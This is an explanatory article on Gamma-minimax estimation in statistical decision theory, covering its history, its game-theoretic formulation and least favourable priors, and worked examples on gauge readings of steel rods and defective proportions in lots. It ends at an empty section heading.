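# Gamma-minimax estimation

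## Estimators, risk and partial prior knowledge

Gamma-minimax estimation is a method in statistical decision theory for estimating an unknown quantity when a statistician has some prior knowledge about it, but not enough to specify a single probability distribution. The statistician instead defines a set, called Γ (capital gamma), of distributions compatible with that knowledge. For each available estimation rule, they find the rule's average error under the distribution in Γ that is worst for it, then choose the rule for which this error is smallest.

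Gamma-minimax estimation lies between two older methods. It reduces to Bayesian estimation when Γ contains a single distribution, and to minimax estimation, which uses no prior knowledge, when Γ contains every possible distribution. Vidakovic (2000) describes it the same way in the tutorial chapter *Γ-Minimax*. The smallest problem in which the Bayesian and minimax methods disagree is enough to show why a method between them is useful.

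### One observation, two estimators

Suppose a workshop cuts steel rods to a nominal length, and an inspector wants to know how far one rod departs from it. Call the departure θ, in micrometres, positive for a rod that is too long and negative for one that is too short. The inspector cannot observe this parameter directly but has one gauge reading x, which follows a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, so about two in three such readings fall within a micrometre of θ.

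An estimator, written δ, is a rule that turns any possible reading x into a guess δ(x). The estimator is the rule itself, not the guess it gives for a particular reading, so the inspector can fix it before taking the reading. The obvious rule is to report the reading, δ(x) = x, and another is to report half of it, δ(x) = x/2. Halving can make sense if most rods are close to nominal, because a large reading is then probably due in part to gauge error.

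To compare the two rules, the inspector needs a measure of error, usually the squared-error loss (δ(x) − θ)², which makes an error of two micrometres four times as bad as an error of one. The loss varies with the reading, so statisticians average it over all the readings that a rod with departure θ could produce and call this average the risk, R(θ,δ). The risk depends on θ, so an estimator can have a low risk for some rods and a high risk for others.

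For any rule that multiplies the reading by a constant c, the risk takes two lines of algebra. The error splits into a part due to the gauge and a part due to the multiplication:

cx − θ = c(x − θ) − (1 − c)θ.

The gauge error x − θ has mean 0 and variance 1, so squaring and averaging removes the cross term and leaves

R(θ, cx) = c² + (1 − c)²θ².

With c = 1 the risk is 1 for every θ. With c = 1/2 it is (1 + θ²)/4.

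| True departure θ | Risk of x | Risk of x/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.73 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 25.25 |

Halving has lower risk for rods within about 1.73 micrometres (the square root of 3) of nominal and higher risk beyond that, by a margin that grows without limit as the deviation increases. Neither rule is better for every rod, so the inspector needs another principle to choose between them.

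### The Bayesian answer and the minimax answer

A Bayesian chooses between estimators using a prior π, a probability distribution over the parameter that is specified before seeing the data. Suppose the workshop's records show that departures follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The inspector can average the risk over this prior to get a single number for each estimator, the Bayes risk r(π,δ). For x it is 1. For x/2 it is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, since the average of θ² under this prior is 1.

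No other estimator does better against this prior. Once the reading is in, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior density by the density of the reading, which gives a function of θ proportional to

exp(−θ²/2 − (x − θ)²/2).

Completing the square turns this into a constant times exp(−(θ − x/2)²), a normal distribution with mean x/2 and variance 1/2. This is the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data. For any guess a, the average of (θ − a)² over the posterior equals the posterior variance plus the squared distance from a to the posterior mean, so the best guess is the posterior mean, here x/2. The Bayes estimator for a prior is the estimator with the smallest Bayes risk for that prior, and under squared-error loss it is the posterior mean.

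Minimax estimation uses no prior and chooses the estimator whose largest risk over all values of θ is smallest. By this criterion x/2 is as bad as an estimator can be, because its risk is unbounded, while the risk of x never exceeds 1.

A Bayesian calculation shows that x is minimax, so no estimator has a largest risk below 1. Take a normal prior with mean 0 and a larger variance τ². By the same algebra, its Bayes estimator multiplies the reading by τ²/(1 + τ²) and has Bayes risk τ²/(1 + τ²). The largest risk of any estimator is at least its average risk under this prior, which is at least τ²/(1 + τ²). This lower bound is already 0.99 when τ = 10, and it approaches 1 as τ grows. Every estimator therefore has a largest risk of at least 1, and the largest risk of x is exactly 1.

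### What the inspector actually knows

The Bayesian answer halves the average error if the prior is right, but if the prior is wrong, the average error has no upper limit. If the rods actually vary with a standard deviation of 5 micrometres instead of 1, the Bayes risk of x/2 is (1 + 25)/4 = 6.5, compared with 1 for the plain reading. A wrong prior does not affect the minimax answer, but only because that answer ignores the records. It is chosen for its worst-case performance over all deviations in length, even a metre, when the inspector may never have seen a rod more than two micrometres off.

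Real prior knowledge mostly falls between these cases. The inspector may be confident that nine rods in ten are within one micrometre of nominal and that none is off by more than two, but not know how the departures are distributed within those limits. Many prior distributions fit that description, and choosing one would assume knowledge the inspector lacks. Γ-minimax estimation uses the partial knowledge by considering every prior that fits it and choosing the estimator that minimizes the largest Bayes risk over those priors.

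### Where the idea came from

This framework comes from Abraham Wald, whose *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treated statistical problems in general as decisions under uncertainty, in which the statistician knows only that the true distribution of the data belongs to some class. One of the book's examples is inspecting a manufactured lot with an unknown proportion of defective units, where the possible decisions are to accept or reject the lot. Estimation fits the same scheme. Wald presented both solutions described above, decision functions that minimise some average risk and those that minimise the maximum risk, which left anyone with partial prior knowledge to choose between them.

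Hodges and Lehmann (1952) soon proposed a compromise in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*. They kept a single guessed prior but allowed only procedures whose maximum risk is within a fixed margin of the minimax risk. For the inspector's gauge, this rules out x/2 however large the margin, because its maximum risk is infinite. Their proposal limits the harm from a bad guess, whereas Γ-minimax replaces the single guess with a set of priors. The two approaches are closely related, as a later section explains.

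Γ-minimax is usually, and it seems wrongly, credited to a paper that Herbert Robbins gave at the Second Berkeley Symposium, published in 1951. Robbins did consider a prior known only to belong to some class, but his remedy was to estimate that prior from data. *Compound Decision Theory and Empirical Bayes Methods* (Zhang, 2003) describes the 1951 paper as making the point that, in a long sequence of independent problems of the same form, the observations from all of them can improve the decision in each.

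In Robbins's example, each parameter is either 1 or −1, and each observation is normal around its parameter with variance 1. The average of many observations is close to the share of 1s minus the share of −1s, so it can be used to estimate both shares. If nine parameters in ten equal 1, the best rule is to decide that a parameter is 1 whenever its observation exceeds about −1.1, rather than 0. A statistician with enough observations can estimate this cut-off without any prior knowledge, which Robbins called an attempt to "lift ourselves by our own bootstraps." The aim is to do nearly as well as if one knew the true prior, without considering a worst case over a set of priors.

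The same holds for the better-known sequel, Robbins's *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956). Robbins started with the estimator that minimises expected squared error under a prior G, then looked for ways to approximate it when G is unknown. For normal data with variance 1, Zhang shows that the Bayes estimator equals x + f′(x)/f(x), where f is the density of the observations across all the problems. G does not appear in this formula. In the workshop, if departures follow the normal prior with variance 1, the readings over many rods follow a normal distribution with variance 2, so f′(x)/f(x) is −x/2 and the formula gives x/2. An inspector with thousands of past readings could estimate f from them and arrive at the halving rule without writing down a prior.

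Some accounts instead credit Robbins's 1964 Rietz Lecture, *The Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistical Decision Problems*, but its abstract gives that claim little support. There, Robbins confined the approach to a problem that recurs "repeatedly and independently with a fixed but unknown" prior, conceded that not every practical problem belongs to such a sequence, and proposed no worst-case criterion. An inspector with one unusual rod and no past readings cannot estimate a prior, and Γ-minimax is meant for that situation.

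Of the papers that usually share the credit for the Γ-minimax criterion, "Rational Decisions", published by the British mathematician I. J. Good in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 1952, is the most likely to have stated it first. Later writers trace to this paper a rule called "type II minimax", which considers every prior consistent with one's beliefs and minimises the largest expected loss among them. This is the Γ-minimax criterion under another name, though the attribution to Good rests on those later writers.

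Kudo's 1967 paper *On Partial Prior Information and the Property of Parametric Sufficiency* gave a fully explicit rule for the case where the statistician knows the probabilities of certain parts of the parameter space but nothing about how the probability is spread within each part. The rule is to weight the largest risk in each part by that part's probability, add up the results and choose the procedure with the smallest total.

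The inspector's knowledge has this form, with probability 0.9 that θ lies within one micrometre of zero and probability 0.1 that it lies between one and two micrometres away. The risk of x/2 is at most 0.5 in the inner part and at most 1.25 in the outer one, so its total is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.575. The total for x is 1, so x/2 is the better of these two estimators. This choice depends on the records about nine rods in ten, vague as they are. Without them, the inspector would know only that θ lies within two micrometres of zero. The whole range would then be a single part, the total for x/2 would rise to 1.25, and x would be the better estimator.

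Kudo's total equals the worst Bayes risk over a set of priors. The worst distribution consistent with the two probabilities puts all of the 0.9 at a departure of exactly one micrometre and all of the 0.1 at exactly two, and the Bayes risk of x/2 under it is 0.575. Kudo noted that the method reduces to the minimax rule when a single part covers the whole parameter space, and to the Bayes rule when the prior information is complete. He also pointed to a similar "modified minimax" principle that Wesler had defined earlier.

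In the same year J. R. Blum and Judah Rosenblatt published *On Partial a priori Information in Statistical Inference* in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics*, which statisticians working on such problems in the 1970s regularly cited. The topic still had no settled name. Among the works that Vidakovic lists, the earliest with a name for it in the title is S. George's 1969 doctoral thesis at Southern Methodist University, *Partial prior information: some empirical Bayes and G-minimax decision functions*. The term may well have been in use earlier, since names seldom appear first in thesis titles. Jackson, O'Donovan, Zimmer and Deely published *G2-minimax estimators in the exponential family* in *Biometrika* in 1970. By 1979 a paper by R. Berger had "Gamma minimax" in its title, the form that statisticians still use.

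## The definition as a game between two players

The criterion itself takes one line. An estimator δ* is Γ-minimax if no other estimator has a smaller worst-case Bayes risk over the priors in Γ:

max over π in Γ of r(π,δ*) = min over δ of [ max over π in Γ of r(π,δ) ].

The number on the right is the Γ-minimax risk. Kudo's total of 0.575 for the halving rule is the inner maximum, which is the worst-case Bayes risk of a single estimator.

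Qiu and Luedtke (2020), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge*, extend this definition to statistical models that a finite list of parameters cannot describe. They replace the inner maximum with a supremum, the smallest number that the Bayes risk does not exceed under any prior in Γ. The two are equal when Γ contains a worst prior, but otherwise the maximum does not exist. For example, if Γ contains the normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation below 5, the Bayes risk of x/2 gets arbitrarily close to 6.5 but never reaches it.

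The criterion minimises and maximises the same quantity, so it has the structure of a zero-sum game, in which one player gains whatever the other loses. The statistician chooses an estimator δ, and an opponent, usually called Nature, chooses a prior π from Γ. The statistician then loses r(π,δ) to Nature. Treating the problem as a game gives a test for whether a proposed estimator is Γ-minimax, and it shows when one can find the estimator by looking for a prior instead.

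### Who moves first

Suppose two machines cut the workshop's rods. One cuts them 1 micrometre too long on average and the other 1 micrometre too short, and departures from nominal length have variance 1 on both. The inspector takes one gauge reading x of a rod, with error variance 1, without knowing which machine cut it. Γ then has two members, the normal priors with means +1 and −1 and variance 1.

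If the opponent has to choose first and openly, the inspector knows which machine cut the rod. Completing the square as before gives the Bayes estimator (x + 1)/2 for the long-cutting machine and (x − 1)/2 for the short-cutting one. The posterior variance is 1/2 for both machines, so the inspector's expected loss is 0.5 either way.

Now the inspector chooses first. If they commit to (x + 1)/2, the opponent picks the short-cutting machine. The inspector's guess is then 1 above the best guess for every reading, which adds 1² to the unavoidable 0.5 and brings the Bayes risk to 1.5. The plain reading x has a Bayes risk of 1 under either machine. The halving rule does better. Both priors have an average θ² of 2, so its Bayes risk is (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75 under each. A better estimator may exist, but the inspector clearly does worse by having to move first.

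In any such game, moving second can never hurt. In symbols,

max over π of [ min over δ of r(π,δ) ] ≤ min over δ of [ max over π of r(π,δ) ].

The left side, the max-min, is what the statistician pays when the opponent moves first. The right side, the min-max, is the Γ-minimax risk. To prove the inequality, take any prior π₀ in Γ and any estimator δ₀. Then

min over δ of r(π₀,δ) ≤ r(π₀,δ₀) ≤ max over π of r(π,δ₀),

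because δ₀ is one of the estimators in the minimum and π₀ is one of the priors in the maximum. The left end does not involve δ₀ and the right end does not involve π₀. The inequality therefore still holds after choosing π₀ to make the left end as large as possible and δ₀ to make the right end as small as possible.

This is useful in practice because each prior in Γ gives a lower bound on the Γ-minimax risk and each estimator gives an upper bound. Hoff's lecture notes *Minimax estimation* (2013) derive the lower bound when Γ contains every prior. The earlier proof that the plain reading x is minimax used the same approach, with normal priors giving the lower bounds and x the upper bound. For the two machines, the bounds so far are 0.5 and 0.75.

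### Checking a candidate

Let π* be a prior in Γ, and let δ* be the Bayes estimator for π*. If no prior in Γ gives δ* a larger Bayes risk than π* does, then the lower and upper bounds on the Γ-minimax risk are equal, so δ* is Γ-minimax and π* is least favourable.

To prove the first claim, take any other estimator δ. Then

max over π of r(π,δ) ≥ r(π*,δ) ≥ r(π*,δ*) = max over π of r(π,δ*).

The first step holds because π* belongs to Γ, the second because δ* is Bayes for π*, and the last because π* is the worst prior in Γ for δ*. So no estimator has a smaller worst case than δ*. For the second claim, take any other prior π in Γ. Then

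min over δ of r(π,δ) ≤ r(π,δ*) ≤ r(π*,δ*) = min over δ of r(π*,δ).

The best estimator for π therefore does at least as well under π as the best estimator for π* does under π*, so π* is least favourable by definition.

Qiu and Luedtke prove the first half in this form. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, prove both halves for a general decision problem. They call the pair a saddle point, meaning that neither player gains by changing only their own choice. The proof needs no assumption about the shape of Γ, the loss or the data. It is enough for a candidate pair to pass these two checks, even if the statistician found it by guessing.

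Wald's problem of the manufactured lot shows how short the checks can be. An inspector samples n rods from a large lot, finds that a share X̄ of them is defective, and wants to estimate the proportion θ of defective rods in the whole lot. Past records give the average proportion over many lots, μ, and nothing else, so Γ contains every prior on θ with mean μ. The candidate is a weighted average of the records and the sample:

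δ*(X̄) = (μ + √n·X̄)/(1 + √n).

The variance of X̄ is θ(1 − θ)/n. Adding the variance of δ* to its squared bias gives

R(θ,δ*) = [θ(1 − θ) + (μ − θ)²]/(1 + √n)² = [μ² + (1 − 2μ)θ]/(1 + √n)².

The θ² terms cancel, so the risk is linear in θ and its average over a prior depends only on the prior's mean. Every prior in Γ has mean μ, so δ* has the same Bayes risk, μ(1 − μ)/(1 + √n)², under all of them. Any prior in Γ is therefore a worst case for δ*, so δ* is Gamma-minimax if it is Bayes for at least one of them. The beta distribution with parameters μ√n and (1 − μ)√n has mean μ, and its posterior mean is δ*, so δ* is Gamma-minimax.

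With 25 sampled rods and an average of 10% defective, the estimator puts one sixth of the weight on 0.1 and five sixths on the sample share, and its Bayes risk is 0.0025 under every prior in Γ. The raw sample share has a Bayes risk of up to 0.0036, reached when every lot is exactly 10% defective. Hoff derives the ordinary minimax estimator, which uses no records. It has the same formula with 1/2 in place of μ, and its risk is about 0.0069 for every θ. Knowing the average therefore lowers the risk the inspector can guarantee by almost two thirds. Qiu and Luedtke prove the result for the mean of any quantity between 0 and 1. Yes-or-no measurements are the hardest case because they have the largest variance for a given mean.

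### Mixing the priors

The two machines fail the check. Each of the estimators (x + 1)/2 and (x − 1)/2 is Bayes for one machine but has a higher Bayes risk under the other. No other pair of prior and estimator can pass, because the lowest possible Bayes risk is 0.5 under each prior and no single estimator reaches 0.5 under both.

The solution is to let the opponent also choose any mixture of the priors in Γ, such as one that puts probability λ on the long-cutting machine and 1 − λ on the short-cutting one. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of Γ. Replacing Γ by its convex hull gives the opponent many more choices but leaves the worst-case Bayes risk of every estimator unchanged, so the estimation problem stays the same.

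The reason is that the Bayes risk is an average of R(θ,δ) over the prior, so averaging two priors averages their Bayes risks:

r(λπ₁ + (1 − λ)π₂, δ) = λ·r(π₁,δ) + (1 − λ)·r(π₂,δ).

The right side cannot exceed the larger of r(π₁,δ) and r(π₂,δ), and the same holds for a mixture of any number of priors. So no mixture is worse for δ than the worst prior in Γ. Since the hull contains Γ, r(π,δ) has the same maximum over both sets. This is true for every δ, so replacing Γ with its hull changes neither the ranking of estimators nor the Γ-minimax estimator. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, notes that under a continuous, bounded loss, adding the limits of such mixtures also leaves the maximum unchanged.

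The max-min, however, can go up. Against a mixture of the two machines, the inspector needs a single estimator that serves for both, so even the best one costs more than 0.5. Suppose the mixture is equal. Readings from the long-cutting machine are normal with mean 1 and variance 2, and those from the short-cutting machine are normal with mean −1 and variance 2. The ratio of the two densities at x is

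exp(−(x − 1)²/4 + (x + 1)²/4) = exp(x),

so the probability that the long-cutting machine made the rod, given the reading, is w = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The posterior mean weights the two machines' estimates accordingly:

w(x + 1)/2 + (1 − w)(x − 1)/2 = x/2 + (2w − 1)/2 = x/2 + ½·tanh(x/2).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so this estimator moves gradually from one machine's rule to the other's. A reading of 0 is equally likely from either machine, and the guess is 0. A reading of 3 almost certainly comes from the long-cutting machine, and the guess is 1.95, close to the 2 that this machine's rule, (x + 1)/2, would give.

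The posterior variance is 1/2 + w(1 − w). The 1/2 remains even when the inspector knows the machine, and the w(1 − w) comes from not knowing it, since the two machines' estimates are 1 apart. Numerical integration over the readings gives an average w(1 − w) of about 0.16, so the Bayes risk is about 0.66. The estimator has the same Bayes risk under each machine separately, because reversing the signs of θ and x turns one machine into the other and reverses the sign of the guess, which leaves the squared error unchanged.

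The estimator now passes both checks in the enlarged game. It is Bayes for the equal mixture, and its Bayes risk is the same under every mixture, so no mixture gives it a higher risk than the equal one. It is therefore Γ-minimax for the hull, and so for the original two priors.

| Estimator | Bayes risk, long-cutting machine | Bayes risk, short-cutting machine | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x + 1)/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
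| (x − 1)/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2x/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| x/2 + ½·tanh(x/2) | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.662 |

The best rule that multiplies the reading by a constant is 2x/3. It comes within 0.005 of the optimum, so the exact solution is hardly worth the trouble in this problem.

With only the two original priors, the opponent gets 0.5 by moving first and 0.66 by moving second. The gap of 0.16 is the extra risk the inspector bears from not knowing the machine. If the opponent can mix the priors, moving second no longer gives an advantage. The lowest risk the inspector can achieve is about 0.63 against a three-to-one mixture and 0.66 against an equal mixture, the same value that the Γ-minimax estimator guarantees. The least favourable prior for the two machines is therefore the equal mixture, which lies outside the original Γ.

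### When the two orders agree

When the max-min equals the min-max, the game has a value, and the statistician can look for the least favourable prior instead of searching through all estimators. This is often much easier, because an estimator is a function of the data, while a prior may be specified by only a few numbers. The theorems that guarantee this equality descend from John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem for games, and all require roughly three conditions.

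The set of priors has to be convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members. The example of the two machines shows what can go wrong otherwise. By the convex-hull argument, the statistician loses nothing by adding any missing mixtures. Grünwald and Dawid do not let the opponent randomise, because choosing a prior by lottery from a convex Γ amounts to choosing one mixed prior that Γ already contains.

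The estimators need a similar property. One way to provide it is to allow randomised estimators, which draw their guess from a probability distribution that depends on the data. Grünwald and Dawid give an example, with no data, in which this matters. A statistician guesses which of two outcomes occurred and loses 1 if wrong and 0 if right, and Γ contains every probability of the first outcome. Always naming the same outcome has a worst-case loss of 1. If the opponent moves first, their best choice is to make the outcomes equally likely, which gives an expected loss of 1/2. The gap closes if the statistician tosses a fair coin, because the expected loss is then 1/2 whatever the opponent does.

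Under squared error, randomising never helps. If a randomised estimator draws its guess A at random, the average of (A − θ)² equals the variance of A plus the squared distance from the mean of A to θ. Reporting the mean instead removes the variance and leaves the other term unchanged for every θ, and therefore for every prior. Randomising doesn't help under any other convex loss either, as Delatte (2026) shows in *Existence of Maximin Priors and Statistical Minimax Theorems*. This is why the inspector could solve the two-machine problem without tossing a coin.

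The third requirement is compactness, which roughly means that a sequence of better and better choices must approach a choice that is itself available. Compactness has different consequences for the two players. Delatte proves that the max-min equals the min-max for every convex Γ, and that a Γ-minimax estimator exists, if the loss is lower semi-continuous (it never jumps upwards in the limit as one guess approaches another), the set of possible guesses is compact, and the data distributions have densities on a common scale. For a normal mean, the possible guesses cover the whole real line, which is not compact. Adding "infinity" as a guess makes the set compact, and giving it an infinite loss ensures that no sensible estimator uses it.

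A least favourable prior may still not exist. When Γ contains every prior on a normal mean, the value of the inspector's original game is 1, but, as Hoff points out, the best estimator's Bayes risk is below 1 under every prior. The normal priors of growing variance from the earlier proof spread their probability ever more thinly and do not converge to a probability distribution. In such cases a sequence of priors can replace the least favourable prior, provided that the minimum Bayes risks under those priors increase to some estimator's worst-case Bayes risk.

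For a least favourable prior to exist, Delatte requires that a sequence of priors whose floors approach the highest possible value has a subsequence converging to a prior in Γ, and that the floor does not drop at the limit. With squared error and normal data, both conditions hold for any closed Γ on a bounded range, for example when no rod can be off by more than two micrometres. They can also hold on an unbounded range. Delatte proves that least favourable priors exist for the normal mean when Γ bounds a moment, such as the average of θ², or requires a fixed share of the probability to be at exactly zero.

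If the statistician chooses among only finitely many estimators and their mixtures, the game always has a value and the statistician always has a minimax choice. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) quotes this theorem from Blackwell and Girshick (1954). The opponent may need to mix, unless the set of risks they can impose is already closed and convex.

When the game has a value and a least favourable prior, the Γ-minimax estimator must be Bayes for that prior, but an estimator that is Bayes for it need not be Γ-minimax. In the guessing problem, every way of guessing is Bayes when the outcomes are equally likely, including always naming the first one, but only guessing by a fair coin toss is Γ-minimax. Delatte shows that if the least favourable prior has only one Bayes estimator, as it does for a normal mean under squared error, that estimator is Γ-minimax.

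### What the opponent stands for

Some accounts, including *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022), describe the player who picks the prior as "an intelligent opponent". The definition doesn't require a real opponent, which would be implausible in the case of workshops cutting steel. The opponent is a way of describing the maximum over the priors in Γ, and the Γ-minimax risk is the same without the game.

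Grünwald and Dawid assume in their game that Nature ignores the decision maker's choice, so both move at once. Likewise, the machines do not respond to the inspector's estimator. The inspector wants a guarantee that holds for whichever machine made the rod, and imagining that an adversary chose the machine is a convenient way to calculate it. When a saddle point exists, the inspector could publish the estimator in advance, because a real adversary who knew it could not cause a higher Bayes risk.

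The game also restricts the opponent, who must choose a prior from Γ, so the guarantee covers only the priors that the statistician put there. Chance then draws θ from the chosen prior, so the opponent can pick θ outright only if Γ contains the distributions that put all their probability on one value. Lim emphasises that the opponent must also commit to a single prior before the data appear. In the workshop, the opponent cannot make the rod come from the short-cutting machine whenever the reading is high and from the long-cutting one whenever it is low. Letting the opponent choose again after each reading gives a different criterion, and for the two machines a different estimator, as a later section explains.

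Lim and Park (2026) argue in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that the least favourable prior should not be read as the belief the statistician ought to hold, even though the Γ-minimax estimator is the Bayes estimator for it. A belief about θ should not depend on what one plans to do with it, whereas the least favourable prior changes with the criterion and with the set of estimators on offer. In Hoff's binomial example, with no prior information and squared-error loss, a least favourable prior for the proportion is the beta distribution with both parameters equal to √n/2. Both parameters are 2.5 for 25 rods and 5 for 100 rods, so planning a larger sample would mean believing more firmly that about half the rods are defective. If the inspector divides the squared error by θ(1 − θ), the uniform distribution becomes least favourable instead, although nothing about the lot has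 changed.

The least favourable prior is not always unique. Hoff notes that, in the binomial problem, the Bayes estimator depends only on the prior's first n + 1 moments (the averages of θ, θ², ..., θⁿ⁺¹), so many priors lead to the same estimator. In the workshop example, the equal mixture does not indicate how many rods each machine cuts. An inspector who learned that the long-cutting machine makes nine rods in ten should replace Γ with the single 90–10 mixture and use its Bayes estimator.

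## How the size of the set of priors shapes the estimator

If Γ contains a single prior π, the worst-case Bayes risk of an estimator is simply r(π,δ), so the Γ-minimax estimator is the Bayes estimator for π. At the other end, Γ contains every prior. The Bayes risk is an average of R(θ,δ) over θ, so under any prior it is at most the largest risk. A prior that puts all its probability on the worst θ reaches that largest risk, which gives

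max over all π of r(π,δ) = max over θ of R(θ,δ).

The two criteria therefore rank estimators identically, so the Γ-minimax estimator is the minimax estimator. The argument uses only priors that each put all their mass on a single value of θ, so a Γ containing only those priors would give the same estimator.

### Adding priors to the set

Between the two ends, adding priors to Γ can raise the Γ-minimax risk or leave it unchanged, but it can never lower it. Suppose every prior in Γ₁ also belongs to Γ₂, and let δ₂ be the Γ₂-minimax estimator. Then

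min over δ of [ max over π in Γ₁ of r(π,δ) ] ≤ max over π in Γ₁ of r(π,δ₂) ≤ max over π in Γ₂ of r(π,δ₂).

The first step holds because δ₂ is one of the estimators in the minimum, and the second because Γ₂ contains every prior in Γ₁. The left end is the Γ₁-minimax risk and the right end is the Γ₂-minimax risk.

The Γ-minimax risk never exceeds the minimax risk. The difference between the two is how much the prior knowledge lowers the smallest risk that can be guaranteed.

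The risk stays the same if the Γ₁-minimax estimator does no worse under any added prior than under the worst prior in Γ₁. Its worst-case risk over Γ₂ then equals the Γ₁-minimax risk, and by the inequality above no estimator can do better over Γ₂. Hoff proves the same result for ordinary minimax estimation when the family of possible data distributions is widened. For example, the average of several readings is minimax for normal data whose variance is below a fixed bound, and it remains minimax if the data can follow any distribution whose variance is below that bound.

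### Four rods from a lot

A small binomial problem shows the whole range. Suppose the inspector wants to estimate the proportion θ of rods in a large lot that are longer than nominal. The machine's setting drifts, so θ varies between lots. From past lots, the inspector knows that θ has mean ½ and variance at most v. They measure four rods and find that x are long.

When only the mean μ of a proportion is known, the Γ-minimax estimator from the previous section pulls the sample share towards μ. If μ = ½, this is the same estimator one would use with no past records, so knowing the mean alone doesn't help and any gain has to come from the bound on the variance.

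Consider estimators of the form δ(x) = ½ + c(x/4 − ½), which ignore the sample if c = 0 and report the sample share if c = 1. The variance of x/4 is θ(1 − θ)/4, and θ(1 − θ) equals ¼ − (θ − ½)², so the risk is

R(θ,δ) = c²θ(1 − θ)/4 + (1 − c)²(θ − ½)² = c²/16 + [(1 − c)² − c²/4](θ − ½)².

Averaging over a prior with mean ½ and variance s turns (θ − ½)² into s:

r(π,δ) = c²/16 + [(1 − c)² − c²/4]s.

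The square bracket is positive when c is below 2/3. The Bayes risk then grows with the variance, and the worst priors in Γ are those with s = v. Minimising over c at s = v gives

c = 16v/(1 + 12v), with Bayes risk v(1 − c).

The comparison so far covers only estimators of one form, but the check from the previous section extends the result to all estimators. For a beta prior with both parameters equal to a, the posterior mean is (x + a)/(4 + 2a), which has the required form with c = 4/(4 + 2a). The variance of this prior is 1/(4(2a + 1)), and choosing a so that it equals v gives the c above. The estimator is therefore Bayes for a prior in Γ, and if c is at most 2/3, no other prior in Γ gives it a higher Bayes risk.

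At v = 1/12, c reaches 2/3. The matching beta prior is the uniform distribution, the estimator is (x + 1)/6, and the bracket is zero, so the risk is 1/36 for every θ. A larger v adds priors to Γ, but the estimator's Bayes risk stays 1/36 under all of them. The Γ-minimax estimator is therefore the unrestricted minimax estimator for all v ≥ 1/12.

| Bound v on the variance | c | Estimator | Γ-minimax risk | Estimate if all 4 rods are long | Largest risk over all θ |
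|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 1/100 | 1/7 | (x + 12)/28 | 0.0086 | 0.57 | 0.184 |
| 1/36 | 1/3 | (x + 4)/12 | 1/54 ≈ 0.0185 | 0.67 | 0.111 |
| 1/20 | 1/2 | (x + 2)/8 | 1/40 = 0.0250 | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| 1/12 | 2/3 | (x + 1)/6 | 1/36 ≈ 0.0278 | 0.83 | 0.028 |
| 1/4 | 2/3 | (x + 1)/6 | 1/36 ≈ 0.0278 | 0.83 | 0.028 |

The estimator (x + 4)/12 is the share of long rods after the inspector adds eight imaginary rods, four of them long, to the four real ones. The inspector adds 24 imaginary rods when v = 1/100 and only two when v = 1/12.

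A proportion with mean ½ has a variance of at most 1/4, which occurs when half the lots contain only long rods and the other half none. The risk stops rising once the variance allowed in Γ reaches a third of that, 1/12. A Γ containing only the uniform prior would give the estimator (x + 1)/6 and the risk 1/36, the same as the set of all priors. The number of priors in Γ matters much less than whether they include a least favourable one.

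It also matters that the records give an upper bound on the variance rather than its exact value. If the variance were known to be exactly 1/6, twice the value at which the risk levels off, any given estimator of this form would have the same Bayes risk under every prior in Γ. The best choice would be c = 8/9, with a risk of 1/54, the same as for a bound of 1/36. When lots vary this much, each tends to be mostly long or mostly short, so a sample of four rods provides a good deal of information about its lot. This doesn't contradict the inequality above, because the set of priors with variance exactly 1/6 and the set with variance at most 1/12 don't contain each other.

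For n rods the same steps give

c = 4nv/(1 + 4(n − 1)v), with Γ-minimax risk v(1 − c),

up to the threshold variance v = 1/(4(√n + 1)). There c = √n/(√n + 1) and the risk is 1/(4(√n + 1)²), and both stay at those values for every larger v. The threshold corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.29 for 4 rods, 0.20 for 25 and 0.15 for 100. An inspector who knows only that the standard deviation is at most 0.2 gains something from this with four rods and nothing with a hundred. For a normal mean, by contrast, the risk never levels off as the bound on the variance grows, as the next section shows.

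Chen, Eichenauer-Herrmann and Lehn (1988), in *Gamma-minimax estimators for the parameters of a multinomial distribution*, treat the problem with more than two categories, such as short, acceptable and long. The least favourable priors are Dirichlet distributions, which extend the beta distribution to several proportions.

### Knowing more moments

The inspector might know more than the mean and a bound on the variance. Suppose they have the counts from thousands of past lots, with four rods measured in each. The probability of each count is the average of a fourth-degree polynomial in θ, so the inspector can learn only the first four moments of θ across lots from these counts. The Bayes estimator for four rods also needs the fifth moment. The natural Γ is then the set of all priors with the four known moments, which usually has infinitely many members.

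*Minimax Estimation of a Random Probability Whose First N Moments are Known* (Skibinsky, 1968) derives the estimator that is minimax over such a set for N trials and N known moments, and shows that its risk exceeds the Bayes risk under the actual prior by at most 2⁻ᴺ. For four rods this bound is 1/16, which is uninformative because neither risk can exceed 1/36. For ten rods it is below 0.001, compared with a minimax risk of 0.0144, so the set acts almost like a single prior even though it is very large.

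Both risks shrink towards zero as N grows, so a small difference between them could still be large relative to the risks themselves. Joshi (1975), in *On the Minimax Estimation of a Random Probability with Known First N Moments*, proved Robbins's conjecture that the ratio of the two risks tends to 1, uniformly over all priors.

### Choosing a set in practice

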